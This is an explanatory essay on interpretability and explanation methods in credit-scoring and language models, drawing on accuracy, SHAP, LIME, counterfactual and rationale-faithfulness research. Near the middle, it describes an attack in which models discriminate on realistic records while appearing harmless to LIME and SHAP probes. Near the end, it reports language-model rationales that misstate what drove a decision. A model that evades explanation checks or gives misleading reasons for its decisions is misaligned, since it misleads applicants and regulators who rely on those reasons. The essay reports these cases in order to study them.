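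Additive models also make it simpler to work out the reasons for an adverse-action notice. A given change in one factor moves the score by the same amount whatever the other factors are, so the lender does not have to average over different orders of changing the factors. It still has to choose a reference applicant to compare against.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives, from linear regression to boosted trees and neural networks, on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. A readable model therefore doesn't have to perform worse, though some lenders may still lose accuracy by switching to one.

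A much broader review supports them, at least against neural networks. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) covers 143 papers that compared the two on 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more factors, as the split of error would predict, but their advantage shrank over the years. The review did not compare additive models with boosted trees, which would have been a harder test.

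*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) presents an additive model that also includes a term for every pair of factors, so that the effect of credit use, for example, can depend on the length of the credit history. The paper tests the model on 300 datasets that already had results from about 30 other models, including the leading boosted trees. The model ranked 11th of 29 in predicting numbers and 7th of 32 in predicting categories. Those ranks are respectable for a model whose parts can all be plotted, but several models that people cannot read ranked higher.

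They then tested what happens when new cases differ from the training data, as they would if a lender began serving a new group of customers. They used an algorithm to find a region of each dataset that would be hard to predict, trained the models on the rest and tested them on that region. On 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison, the additive model lost less performance than LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree model, as measured by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. The average difference was 0.25, but two datasets account for much of that, and the median is only about 0.12. The datasets involved predicting quantities such as house prices, so the result may not carry over to loan defaults. Still, it suggests that simpler models have an advantage that ordinary accuracy tests miss, because those tests draw the training and test cases from the same source.

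It is less clear that anyone could read this model, because its pair terms improve accuracy by making it more like the ensembles it is meant to replace. With 20 factors, it has 20 curves and 190 pair terms, each plotted as a surface. A person could inspect any one of them, but following the whole calculation for one applicant would be tedious.

A lender also can't tell in advance which readable method will suit its data. Billa and colleagues compared readable methods on 216 real datasets. The ranking was fairly stable for predicting numbers, with additive models built from small trees near the top. But it wasn't stable for predicting one of two outcomes, such as default or repayment, and the characteristics of a dataset gave little guidance about which method would do best. A lender that tries one scorecard, finds it two points worse than System A and gives up may have tried the wrong kind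 of readable model.

### Forcing a credit model to treat income consistently

A lender can also keep its ensemble and add the monotone constraints described earlier, which make its reasons more sensible without making it readable.

*Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, by de Haro Rodríguez, Alonso and two colleagues, shows what is lost when real loans are assessed only with models people can read. It compares two versions of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, trained on data from LendingClub, a large US lending platform. One version was free to find any pattern, while the other had to follow financial common sense, so that, for example, a higher income could never make a borrower look riskier.

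The constrained version of the model was slightly less accurate, with a difference "in the second decimal". The measure isn't named in the article. If accuracy fell by 0.01, the lender would make 100 more errors among its 10,000 applicants, but a fall of 0.01 in AUC can't be converted directly into a number of errors. The most important factors, including the loan's term and the borrower's income, stayed largely the same.

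Individual scores changed more than the overall figure suggests. The constraints pulled predictions towards the average, so risky borrowers looked safer and safe borrowers looked riskier. Predicted risk rose for some young borrowers with high incomes. If a lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, an applicant whose score falls from 27% to 24% gets the loan.

The scores of some borrowers who later defaulted fell more sharply than those of borrowers who repaid, so some applicants changed places in the ranking. Moving the cut-off can't restore the original order. If every score had shrunk towards the average in proportion, the order would have stayed the same, and the lender could have lowered its cut-off to refuse the same people as before.

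Nair and colleagues found the reverse in their simulated data, where the constrained network did slightly better. Both results are possible because a constraint reduces estimation error when it matches the real pattern and adds approximation error when it doesn't. The LendingClub result suggests that some real borrowers, or at least their records, don't fit the expected pattern.

### Free text and images

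Loan applications have columns that people can interpret, whereas text and images don't. A rule that adds up the brightness of individual pixels would be short enough to write down, but nobody could make sense of it and it would recognise little. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a complex model may be the only feasible option for tasks such as facial recognition and diagnosis from medical images.

One compromise is to make a complex model translate its input into concepts that people understand, then decide using only those concepts. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, tried this with BERT, an early language model. When they restricted it to concepts that people had defined, its performance fell from 68.68% to 60.75% at classifying insurance claims and from 84.16% to 77.41% on beer reviews. The average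 loss was 7.34 points, about seven times the gap between Systems A and B.

The model lost no accuracy when it could learn its own concepts, so the loss came from requiring concepts that people had chosen, not from passing the decision through a small set of concepts. Claims contain relevant details that nobody thought to put on the list. BERT dates from 2018 and is very small by current standards, so the size of the loss may be different for newer models, but a list that omits something important would limit them too.

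Image models that learn concepts without human labels are especially likely to lose accuracy, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025). Their designers add strong penalties during training to push the concepts towards something a person could recognise. The loss seems to come from making the concepts meaningful, whether through a fixed list or through penalties. Some designers recover the accuracy by adding a side channel, which lets information reach the decision without passing through the concepts. But then the concepts no longer fully explain the decision, and a lender or hospital that cited them as its reasons might be leaving out the real reason.

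Requiring only part of a model to be readable can have little effect on its performance. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) restricted some internal layers of models that answer questions about images to a limited set of features that researchers can label. Performance dropped slightly in one model and improved in another. This helps researchers study a model, but most of the calculation remains unreadable, so it wouldn't satisfy someone who needs the full reasons for a decision.

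### Whether people understand readable models

In all these comparisons, the researchers decided in advance which models count as readable. Bell and colleagues asked people instead. They recruited 168 education workers for the task about pupils and 168 real estate workers for the task about houses. Each person saw one complex model and one readable one, in random order. The complex model was a random forest, which some people saw with an after-the-fact explanation based on Shapley values. The readable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear formula.

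The participants predicted the model's output for a particular pupil or house and identified the factor that most influenced its outputs overall. On average, they did no better with the readable models on either task, and they rated those models as more confusing. Many who saw the decision tree assumed that the factor at the top of the diagram was the most important, even when it wasn't. Bell and colleagues think the extra detail may have overloaded people.

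The experiment has some limits as a test of readability. Every participant saw a list of their model's most important factors, so they could answer the second question without following any calculation. Some participants misunderstood that question and looked for the factor that mattered most in the individual case. Predicting a model's output is also different from checking whether a stated reason is true, which a refused applicant or a regulator would want to do.

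The results weaken the argument that applicants will understand a scorecard better. A scorecard still helps the lender give the correct reasons for a decision, even if the applicant could not have predicted the score.

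## Explaining a model after it has decided

A lender can keep using System A, the tree ensemble, for every decision and produce the reasons with a separate method. The decisions don't change, so accuracy stays at 89%. But recent mathematical work suggests that an applicant may learn very little from these reasons about how System A would treat her next application, unless she also knows how complicated the model is or how widely the explanation applies.

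### An applicant who follows the advice

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her she would get it with a balance of $14,000. This counterfactual explanation is true, because the model approves a record identical to hers except for the balance. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years.

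Her plan assumes that saving more than $14,000 would do no harm and that the advice will still hold when she is 34, but the bank told her neither. Either assumption could be false for a model like System A. Suppose it approves a 32-year-old with $14,000 but refuses a 34-year-old with the same balance, because some of its trees treat people over 33 differently. If she saves the money and reapplies at 34, she is refused again, even though the bank's explanation was correct and its model hasn't changed.

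Advice can also fail because the applicant's circumstances change in ways nobody planned. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated people whose circumstances followed a trend while the model stayed fixed. The stronger the trend, the more often the advice failed, even when it came from methods designed to allow for uncertainty about the applicant. Applicants may also have to compete for a limited number of loans. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example in which someone follows the advice but loses out to a newcomer with a higher score.

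### When an explanation is informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026), by Günther, Szabados and three colleagues, examines what someone can work out about a model from an explanation of one decision. It starts with F, the set of models that she considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the model's output for her own data rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more:

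F_predict = the models in F that give her the same output

F_explain = the models in F that give her the same output and for which the same explanation is valid

Ruling out a few models isn't enough to make an explanation useful. Suppose an applicant learns only that none of a decision tree's cut-offs exactly matches any of her values. If one of those values is $4,000, she can rule out a tree with a cut-off at $4,000, but a tree with a cut-off a fraction of a cent higher could treat every other applicant just as the excluded tree would.

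Günther and colleagues therefore look at what the remaining models could do to other people. Take a random list of applicants, S, and consider every combination of outputs that the models in F_predict could give them. The explanation is informative if the models in F_explain sometimes can't produce all of those combinations:

Probability (F_explain allows fewer combinations on S than F_predict) > 0

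If the explanation is uninformative, any pattern of outputs that was possible before she read it is still possible afterwards.

A model's complexity affects how much an applicant can learn from an explanation. For example, a model that uses only savings refuses the applicant at $4,000, and she learns that it would approve her at $14,000. If she knows that it has a single cut-off, she can conclude that it approves everyone above $14,000. If it may have two, it could refuse people with $20,000, but then it couldn't approve people with $30,000. If there is no limit on the number of cut-offs, she has learned only what happens at exactly $14,000.

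### Results for four kinds of explanation

The table gives the main theorems. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when each factor changes slightly, and LIME produces a variant of the gradient. An anchor is a rule, such as "under 35 with less than $5,000 saved", together with the share of people meeting the rule who get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
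|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth models, even if their steepness is limited | Smooth models whose steepness is limited and can't change abruptly |
| Shapley values | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the share is below 100% | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the share is 100% |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and all continuous models | Trees of limited depth, or any of these models if no closer record would change the decision |

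The negative results rest on a similar idea. If a model can be as complex as its designer likes, the designer can change its output on a tiny part of the data to produce the required explanation, without changing how the model treats anyone on the list. This also works for Shapley values, which depend on records that mix the applicant's values with other people's. Every mixed record shares at least one exact value with the applicant, and a deep enough tree can treat such records separately from everyone on the list. An applicant would face the same problem even if she pooled her letter with those of a thousand others.

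The exceptions in the table work because they describe the model's decisions across a whole region. If an anchor holds for 100% of the people who meet its rule, the applicant knows the decision for all of them. If a counterfactual is the closest possible one, the model refuses everyone who is more similar to the applicant than the counterfactual is. But software usually searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it has found the closest.

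A model can be readable and still have uninformative explanations. In an additive model, Shapley values correctly give the contribution of each factor's curve. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that these values are uninformative if the curves can jump any number of times, because you then can't infer, for example, the income curve's height at one income from its height at another.

The negative results are demanding because they require the applicant to rule out possibilities with certainty. A model trained on real loans is unlikely to approve people at exactly $14,000 and at no other amount, so her guess that more savings would help will often be right. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning from probabilities to future research. They also assume that every factor varies continuously, but credit files contain many yes-or-no entries.

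The positive results, however, guarantee little in practice. Even System A has limited depth, because a thousand trees with six levels each could be merged into one tree with at most 6,000 levels. But the proof for limited trees relies on a list of about 2^6000 applicants, far more people than could ever exist. Günther and colleagues accept that an explanation must be informative, but not only informative, to be useful.

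### Whether the cost in accuracy returns

If explanations support conclusions only when the model is simple, the lender may have to simplify System A and lose the accuracy it wanted to protect.

The theorems don't prove that accuracy is lost, because they don't cover accuracy, and a simpler model can be more accurate when data are limited. The limits also allow models that nobody could read. For example, a large neural network meets the conditions of the gradient theorem if its steepness is limited and changes gradually.

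A limit on how steeply the score can change could have helped the applicant who was told to save. Suppose the bank had told her that the improved record would score 610, with 600 needed for approval, and that the score never changes by more than 2 points per year of age. She would have known that turning 34 could lower her score by at most 4 points. The bank can't currently give this guarantee with System A, because its scores move in jumps.

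Monotone constraints also make explanations more informative. They ensure that a better value on any factor never lowers an applicant's score. An applicant who knows this can infer that if she would be approved at $14,000, so would everyone whose record is at least as good on every factor. In the studies described earlier, these constraints changed accuracy only slightly, and not always for the worse. But it isn't clear whether a constraint on age should favor older or younger applicants.

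The lender can also keep the model unchanged and examine how it treats records similar to one applicant's. If the lender finds that every record within a certain range gets the same decision, it can report that range with the explanation, which makes the explanation informative however complicated the model is outside the range. This takes computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy. The dilemma remains for applicants whose range is too narrow to be useful, because the lender can give them a better explanation only by changing the model.

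*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with the developer setting how much disagreement to allow. Applicants might get more consistent reasons, but a model trained this way may refuse different people. The lender would therefore lose the main advantage of explaining a model afterwards, which is that its decisions stay the same.

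### Methods that disagree

The theorems concern explanations calculated exactly. A lender also has to choose a method, and popular methods often give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of responses to a separate study with 24 data scientists, the participant either used an arbitrary rule to choose between explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

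Testing which explanation is more faithful may not settle the matter, because the tests can conflict too, as Shanklin and colleagues showed.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, on a credit-risk model. The methods' overall rankings shared eight of their top ten factors, but LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender could therefore be fairly confident about which factors matter in general and still not know which to rank first.

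SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision when it is run more than once, because it usually saves time by comparing each person with a random sample of past cases. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it repeatedly on the same models and people, with a new sample of 100 cases each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the leading factor differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. If the lender ran SHAP twice on its 1,500 refusals and the leading factor differed at the same rate, about 640 letters would open with a different reason the second time.

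That was an unusually bad case. With the same kind of network on a smaller German credit dataset, the usual leading factor ranked first in about 96% of runs. But a confident prediction does not guarantee that the reasons given for it will be stable from run to run.

Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the random sample with a small set of representative cases made the runs much more consistent, but the top three factors often differed from those SHAP gave when it used all the training data. A lender could also make its reasons repeatable by reusing one random sample for every letter, but that sample might not be the right one. Larger samples improve stability but take longer. Even with 100 cases, producing explanations for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. With few factors, an exact Shapley calculation avoids the random sampling.

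Some disagreement between explanations reflects real differences between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction about the same person, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these comparisons, at least one of the three leading factors differed. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same applicant and give her different but accurate reasons.

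### How a lender could choose its reasons

If several explanations are defensible, a lender can pick the one least likely to cause trouble. It could also design a model to produce harmless-looking reasons. Suppose everyone from one district lacks a savings account and everyone else has one. The table compares two models that treat all of these people identically but differ on combinations of district and savings that never occur. The last two rows divide the applicant's 80-point shortfall using the Shapley method described earlier, with an account holder from another district as the reference.

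| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, other district (reference) | 640 | 640 |
| No savings, this district (applicant) | 560 | 560 |
| No savings, other district (never occurs) | 560 | 640 |
| Savings, this district (never occurs) | 640 | 560 |
| Points lost to having no savings | 80 | 0 |
| Points lost to living in this district | 0 | 80 |

Both models refuse the applicant, but the lender's letter would cite her lack of savings under the first model and her address under the second. The lender could choose either model without changing any decision. Günther and colleagues prove a related result, that Shapley values can be uninformative when two factors always move together, even for models simple enough that the values would otherwise be informative.

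In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness to attack LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on artificial records, many of which don't resemble real people. The researchers built models that discriminated when a record looked real and used a harmless factor when it looked artificial, so the explanations could hide the discrimination. An applicant couldn't detect this from her letter. A regulator with access to the model would have a better chance, but would need to test it on realistic records, not just check the lender's explanations.

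### Grounds for contesting a decision

The EU's highest court reasoned that people need explanations in order to contest decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanation methods don't give people strong enough grounds to do so. Suppose a counterfactual shows a rejected loan applicant that someone almost identical to her would have been approved. She objects that the lender should treat such similar people alike. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and the mistake might be the other person's approval.

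They prove similar results for LIME and anchors. An explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's data. Most models make such errors, so a lender could accept the criticism and still stand by its refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence that should change a lender's decision by the lender's own standards. An applicant has a strong case if the lender used wrong information and the correct information would have led to approval. She therefore needs to see her data and try different values in the model. She may also have relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a contract for a better job.

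Other models can provide further evidence about a refusal. Suppose the lender could have trained 100 models that it had equal reason to trust, and 30 of them would approve the applicant it refused. Either those 30 or the other 70 must be wrong about her, so a lender that picks one at random has at least a 30% chance of picking a model that is wrong. This disagreement is a reason to review her case, but it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because that depends on which group is right.

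Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to this evidence. They acknowledge that lenders might object to the cost of training many models and the risk of exposing trade secrets, but question whether a lender that can't support a challenge should automate the decision at all. This goes beyond *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the court suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result.

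An explanation of a single decision may well be enough when the data are wrong. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed payment on her file, and she can prove that she never missed one. The explanation then describes how the model treats her true record, so she doesn't need to infer anything about other records. She could use it to get the loan even if it is uninformative under the definition above.

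### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that lenders send an "explanation card" to prevent disappointments like the 32-year-old's. The card states the circumstances in which an explanation holds. Their sample card is for a decision tree trained on German credit records. The advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. This advice remains valid if she saves more, but not necessarily if she opens a checking account. Her housing and other loans don't affect the advice, but a new job or more dependants might. The card also describes similar applicants who would get the same refusal and advice.

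The 32-year-old could have learned from such a card whether the advice would still hold at 34. Günther and colleagues prove that adding a region in which the decision stays the same makes a counterfactual informative. The lender can add this region without simplifying the whole model. Applicants may also find something on the card worth challenging. The German applicant, for example, could reasonably ask why opening a checking account might count against her.

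The researchers designed a second card for doctors who use Shapley values, which are easy to misread. In one of their heart disease examples, the Shapley values for age were higher among older patients, which suggested that a patient's predicted risk would rise with age. But when the researchers raised only the patient's age in the model, the predicted risk fell, because the Shapley values of other factors changed as well. The card shows how much the prediction changes with age for similar patients. If the change varies widely among them, the doctor knows not to treat the Shapley values as a guide to the effect of age.

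Cards would be harder to produce for System A than for the single tree in the German example. Each leaf of a tree is already a region with one decision, but in an ensemble the lender has to check how a thousand trees combine. The card would also describe only the current model, so an applicant who spends two years saving could still be refused if the lender retrains it. Günther and colleagues leave to future studies whether cards reduce misunderstandings. A card also doesn't widen the range within which the advice holds. If that range is narrow, the applicant learns not to rely on the advice but still doesn't know how to get the loan.

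## Systems that write their reasons before deciding

Explaining a lender's decision after it is made does not change the decision. If a language model writes its reasons before deciding, however, the reasons become part of the calculation. Suppose the lender replaces System A with a language model that reads each application and answers "approve" or "refuse". Telling the model to give reasons before it answers can change who gets a loan, even if the model, the applications and the lending policy stay the same.

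### How the reasons enter the calculation

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece from all the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. The words it writes therefore become input, as the lender's words are. If the model has just written a sentence about a missed payment, that sentence can influence the answer much as a line in the application would.

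Let x be the application with the lender's instructions, y the answer and r a rationale. A model that answers immediately picks its answer with probability p(y | x). For a model that writes a rationale first, the probability of an answer is

Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over every rationale the model might write.

Take an applicant with a steady job and a recent missed payment. Suppose that 60% of the time the model writes about the missed payment, and then refuses her with probability 0.9. The other 40% of the time it writes about her job, and then refuses her with probability 0.2. Her overall chance of refusal is

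0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The same model might refuse her with probability 0.45 if it had to answer immediately. In ordinary probability theory, averaging over r would give 0.45 again, but here it might not, because the model doesn't average over r when it answers immediately. It calculates the probability of a different text, in which the answer comes straight after the application.

The lender can also ask for reasons afterwards. The model then picks its answer y from p(y | x) before writing its rationale r from p(r | x, y). *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) points out that only reasoning written before an answer can have caused it, although reasons written afterwards may still correctly describe what drove the answer. In the paper's tests, models that explained first tended to be more confident in their answers.

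Asking for reasons can change the answer even when the answer comes first, because the request is part of the model's input. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a language model that identifies a cell's type from a list of its most active genes. The model classified 2,000 cells twice, with prompts that differed only in a line asking for a rationale below the answer. With that line, it named a different type for 18.2% of the cells. It changed 140 right answers to wrong ones and 57 wrong answers to right ones, and its accuracy fell from 45% to 41%. Most of the other changes replaced one wrong type with another.

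A lender therefore can't assume that asking a system for reasons after its decision will leave the decision unchanged. To avoid affecting decisions, the lender would have to record each one first and request the reasons in a separate step.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a model gets 860 of 1,000 cases right without writing a rationale. When it has to write one first, 60 of its answers change, 35 from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong.

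| | Right with rationale | Wrong with rationale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without rationale | 835 | 25 | 860 |
| Wrong without rationale | 35 | 105 | 140 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

When the model writes a rationale before deciding, its accuracy rises from 86% to 87%, because it gains 35 right answers and loses 25. The decision changes for 60 people, six times the net gain of 10, and 25 of them get a wrong answer where the same model would have been right without a rationale.

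The gain could easily be luck. If each changed answer were equally likely to be an improvement or a new error, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 would occur about a quarter of the time. A lender that tested the rationale on 10,000 applications and saw 350 improvements and 250 new errors could be much more confident, since chance would almost never produce a split that uneven. A pilot with a few hundred cases, however, might show that many decisions change but not whether the changes are for the better.

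### Experiments that add only a rationale

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify 300 documents from each of five datasets and support each answer with quotations. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a prompt that asked only for the answer.

| Task | GPT-4, quotes first | GPT-4, quotes after | Gemini, quotes first | Gemini, quotes after |
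|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | −3.2 | +0.4 | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| Checking scientific claims | −1.0 | +2.7 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| Spotting personal attacks | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.3 | +2.5 |
| Comparing medical treatments | +7.9 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +7.2 |
| Checking health claims | +5.0 | +10.2 | +3.2 | +2.2 |

The requirement helped on the two medical tasks and made little difference or did some harm on the others. GPT-4 did significantly better on some tasks when it answered before quoting, but the order made no significant difference for Gemini. Much of the benefit on the medical tasks therefore can't have come from the model reading its own quotations. Either the request for quotations or the sample answers in the prompt, which apparently included evidence that people had marked, may have helped.

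The largest gain in the quotes-first columns is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4's accuracy of 88.8% covers only 179 of the 300 documents. When it had to quote before comparing treatments, it produced no valid quotation for the other 121, which may have been harder. A lender that owes reasons to everyone it refuses can't leave out the cases in which its system fails to give any. If those failures counted as errors, GPT-4's accuracy would be 53%.

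These are old models, but newer ones also change their answers. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with its hidden reasoning switched off, on 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model judged whether a character's behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. It did this with and without writing a rationale first, and with three amounts of background information.

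The rationale changed 7% to 8% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers, while accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +0.3 points. When the model was given only the country, for example, about 188 answers changed, but the number of right answers rose by only about eight. This closely resembles the 1,000-case example. Some of the changes may be noise, because the researchers ran each version once and such models can vary slightly between identical runs.

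With a rationale, a small open model from Google's Gemma 4 family changed 13% to 15% of its answers and gained 1.9 to 5.5 points, though its two runs also used slightly different software. A further test suggests one reason the rationale helped. Singh and colleagues asked the model only whether a rule of etiquette applied to a story, not whether the character had followed it. Without a rationale, the model confused the two questions. When the rule did apply, the model wrongly answered that it didn't 56 points more often if the character had broken it than if the character had followed it. With a rationale, the gap fell to 15 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no such confusion even without a rationale, so it had less to gain.

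A lender's decision can contain similar steps. A model might have to determine whether a policy on self-employed applicants applies before assessing whether the applicant meets its terms. Writing the steps down could help a weak model keep them separate, though a stronger model might not need to.

In medicine, results have been worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) compared immediate answers with step-by-step reasoning for 95 language models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text in nine languages. Reasoning consistently lowered the performance of 86.3% of the models. Health records are often long, fragmented and full of irrelevant detail, so this finding seems to conflict with Elbakian and Carton's suggestion that asking for evidence helps most with long documents. The results may differ because a model that has to quote must keep to the record, while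 one that reasons freely can build on an early misreading.

### When there is no right answer

Some decisions depend on how much risk to accept, so nobody can score them as right or wrong. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models choices between pairs of gambles, such as one with a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. They asked for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a short mathematical explanation. They then compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

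For most conversational models, a one-sentence explanation brought their choices closer to those of the imaginary agent, but a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, moving away from the agent with both kinds of explanation. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without training in mathematical reasoning may just write more when asked for mathematics, without choosing more rationally.

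More than half of the models trained to reason, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose almost the same way whatever explanation the researchers requested. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles and didn't compare explaining before the choice with explaining after it. Even so, it shows that the wording of a request for reasons can affect how much risk a model accepts. A lender that changed "give a reason" to "show your calculation" to satisfy a regulator might approve a riskier or safer set of borrowers without meaning to.

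### Models that reason by default

Many recent models write out long reasoning before every answer, whether or not the user asks for an explanation. Providers often hide this text. A duty to explain may add little to such a model's computation, because the model would have reasoned anyway.

Reasoning in writing before answering can make a model much more accurate on hard problems. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, like the one in its title. On the hardest questions about the most complex plausible sentences, Claude's accuracy rose from 18.0% to 58.8% when it could reason first. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text, so writing gives it more steps and somewhere to keep intermediate results. But reasoning also lowered accuracy on some easier items, such as medium questions about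 the simplest implausible sentences, where accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.5%.

As in the comparison of readable and complex models, overall accuracy can hide worse performance at the cut-off a lender uses. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared the same models with and without reasoning in detecting unsafe text and false statements. Reasoning raised overall accuracy but could reduce the share of bad cases the models caught at the cut-offs that matter most in practice.

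This comparison is impossible for some models. Singh and colleagues could not switch off the reasoning in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they could not test the model without it. The model first reasons in hidden text, which may shape its answer, but it writes the explanation an applicant would see only after answering.

### Training a model to give reasons

A lender that trains a language model on its past loans can include reasons in the training examples. This seems to work better than asking for reasons only after training. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) trained models to judge whether images were persuasive. Models trained only on the correct labels did not readily become good at writing rationales when asked, while models also trained on written rationales could produce them and remained competitive in accuracy. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports consistent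 gains from training on explanations in tasks such as rating the quality of conversations.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* makes the strongest case that explaining improves accuracy. In its method, one language model writes rules that describe patterns in the data, another makes predictions using only those rules, and a third uses the prediction errors to revise the first model's instructions. The cycle repeats until the errors stop falling. The table shows the results for predicting which customers will leave a bank.

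| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% |
| Predictions without explanations | 90.3% |
| Explanations without the revision step | 83.8% |
| One pass, without repetition | 73.6% |

The full method scored 1.8 points higher than a model that gave no explanations, but a single pass scored nearly 17 points lower. A lender that only added "explain, then decide" to its model's instructions would be closer to the single pass. Part of the gain probably comes from learning from mistakes, which a system could do without giving explanations. The explanations are also general rules about customers, not reasons for one person's result. The paper calls them faithful when they match the true patterns in the data, but a US lender has to report what its model actually used, even if using it was a mistake.

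Models can also be trained to write reasons that someone else can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could verify. The solutions also became easier for people to check, but the model gained less accuracy than one trained only to get the right answer. The researchers called this gap a "legibility tax". School mathematics has definite answers, so the gap may be quite different for loan decisions.

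A statement can be checkable and correct and still have little to do with the decision. Fang and colleagues examined BioReason, a model that predicts disease from a DNA sequence and written information about genes. Its rationales often misstated the mutation, so the researchers trained it to name the mutation correctly, which it learned to do only for sequences it had seen in training. When they then scrambled the DNA, the model's accuracy in naming the mutation fell by 55 points, but its accuracy in predicting the disease fell by only 2, because the predictions depended mainly on the written information. A doctor could have confirmed the mutation in the rationale and wrongly concluded that the prediction was based on it.

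### Whether the rationale gives the real reasons

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful from whether people find it convincing and whether it helps them do something. Language models are good at writing convincing text, so a sensible rationale is weak evidence that it gives the real reasons.

One way to test a rationale is to see whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other language models then predicted its answer for a real patient who differed in one or two respects, first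 without seeing the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removed:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations reduced observers' errors in predicting the models' answers by 11% to 37%. For example, an observer who predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 85 with them makes 15 errors instead of 20, a reduction of 25%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that an outsider lacks.

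Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone relying on the stated principle would have missed that the victims' sex changed the outcome.

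When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead readers about the next person if that person differed from the first in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the misleading explanations mostly came from the models' difficulty in describing how they used the most relevant facts, and generally not from concealed social bias.

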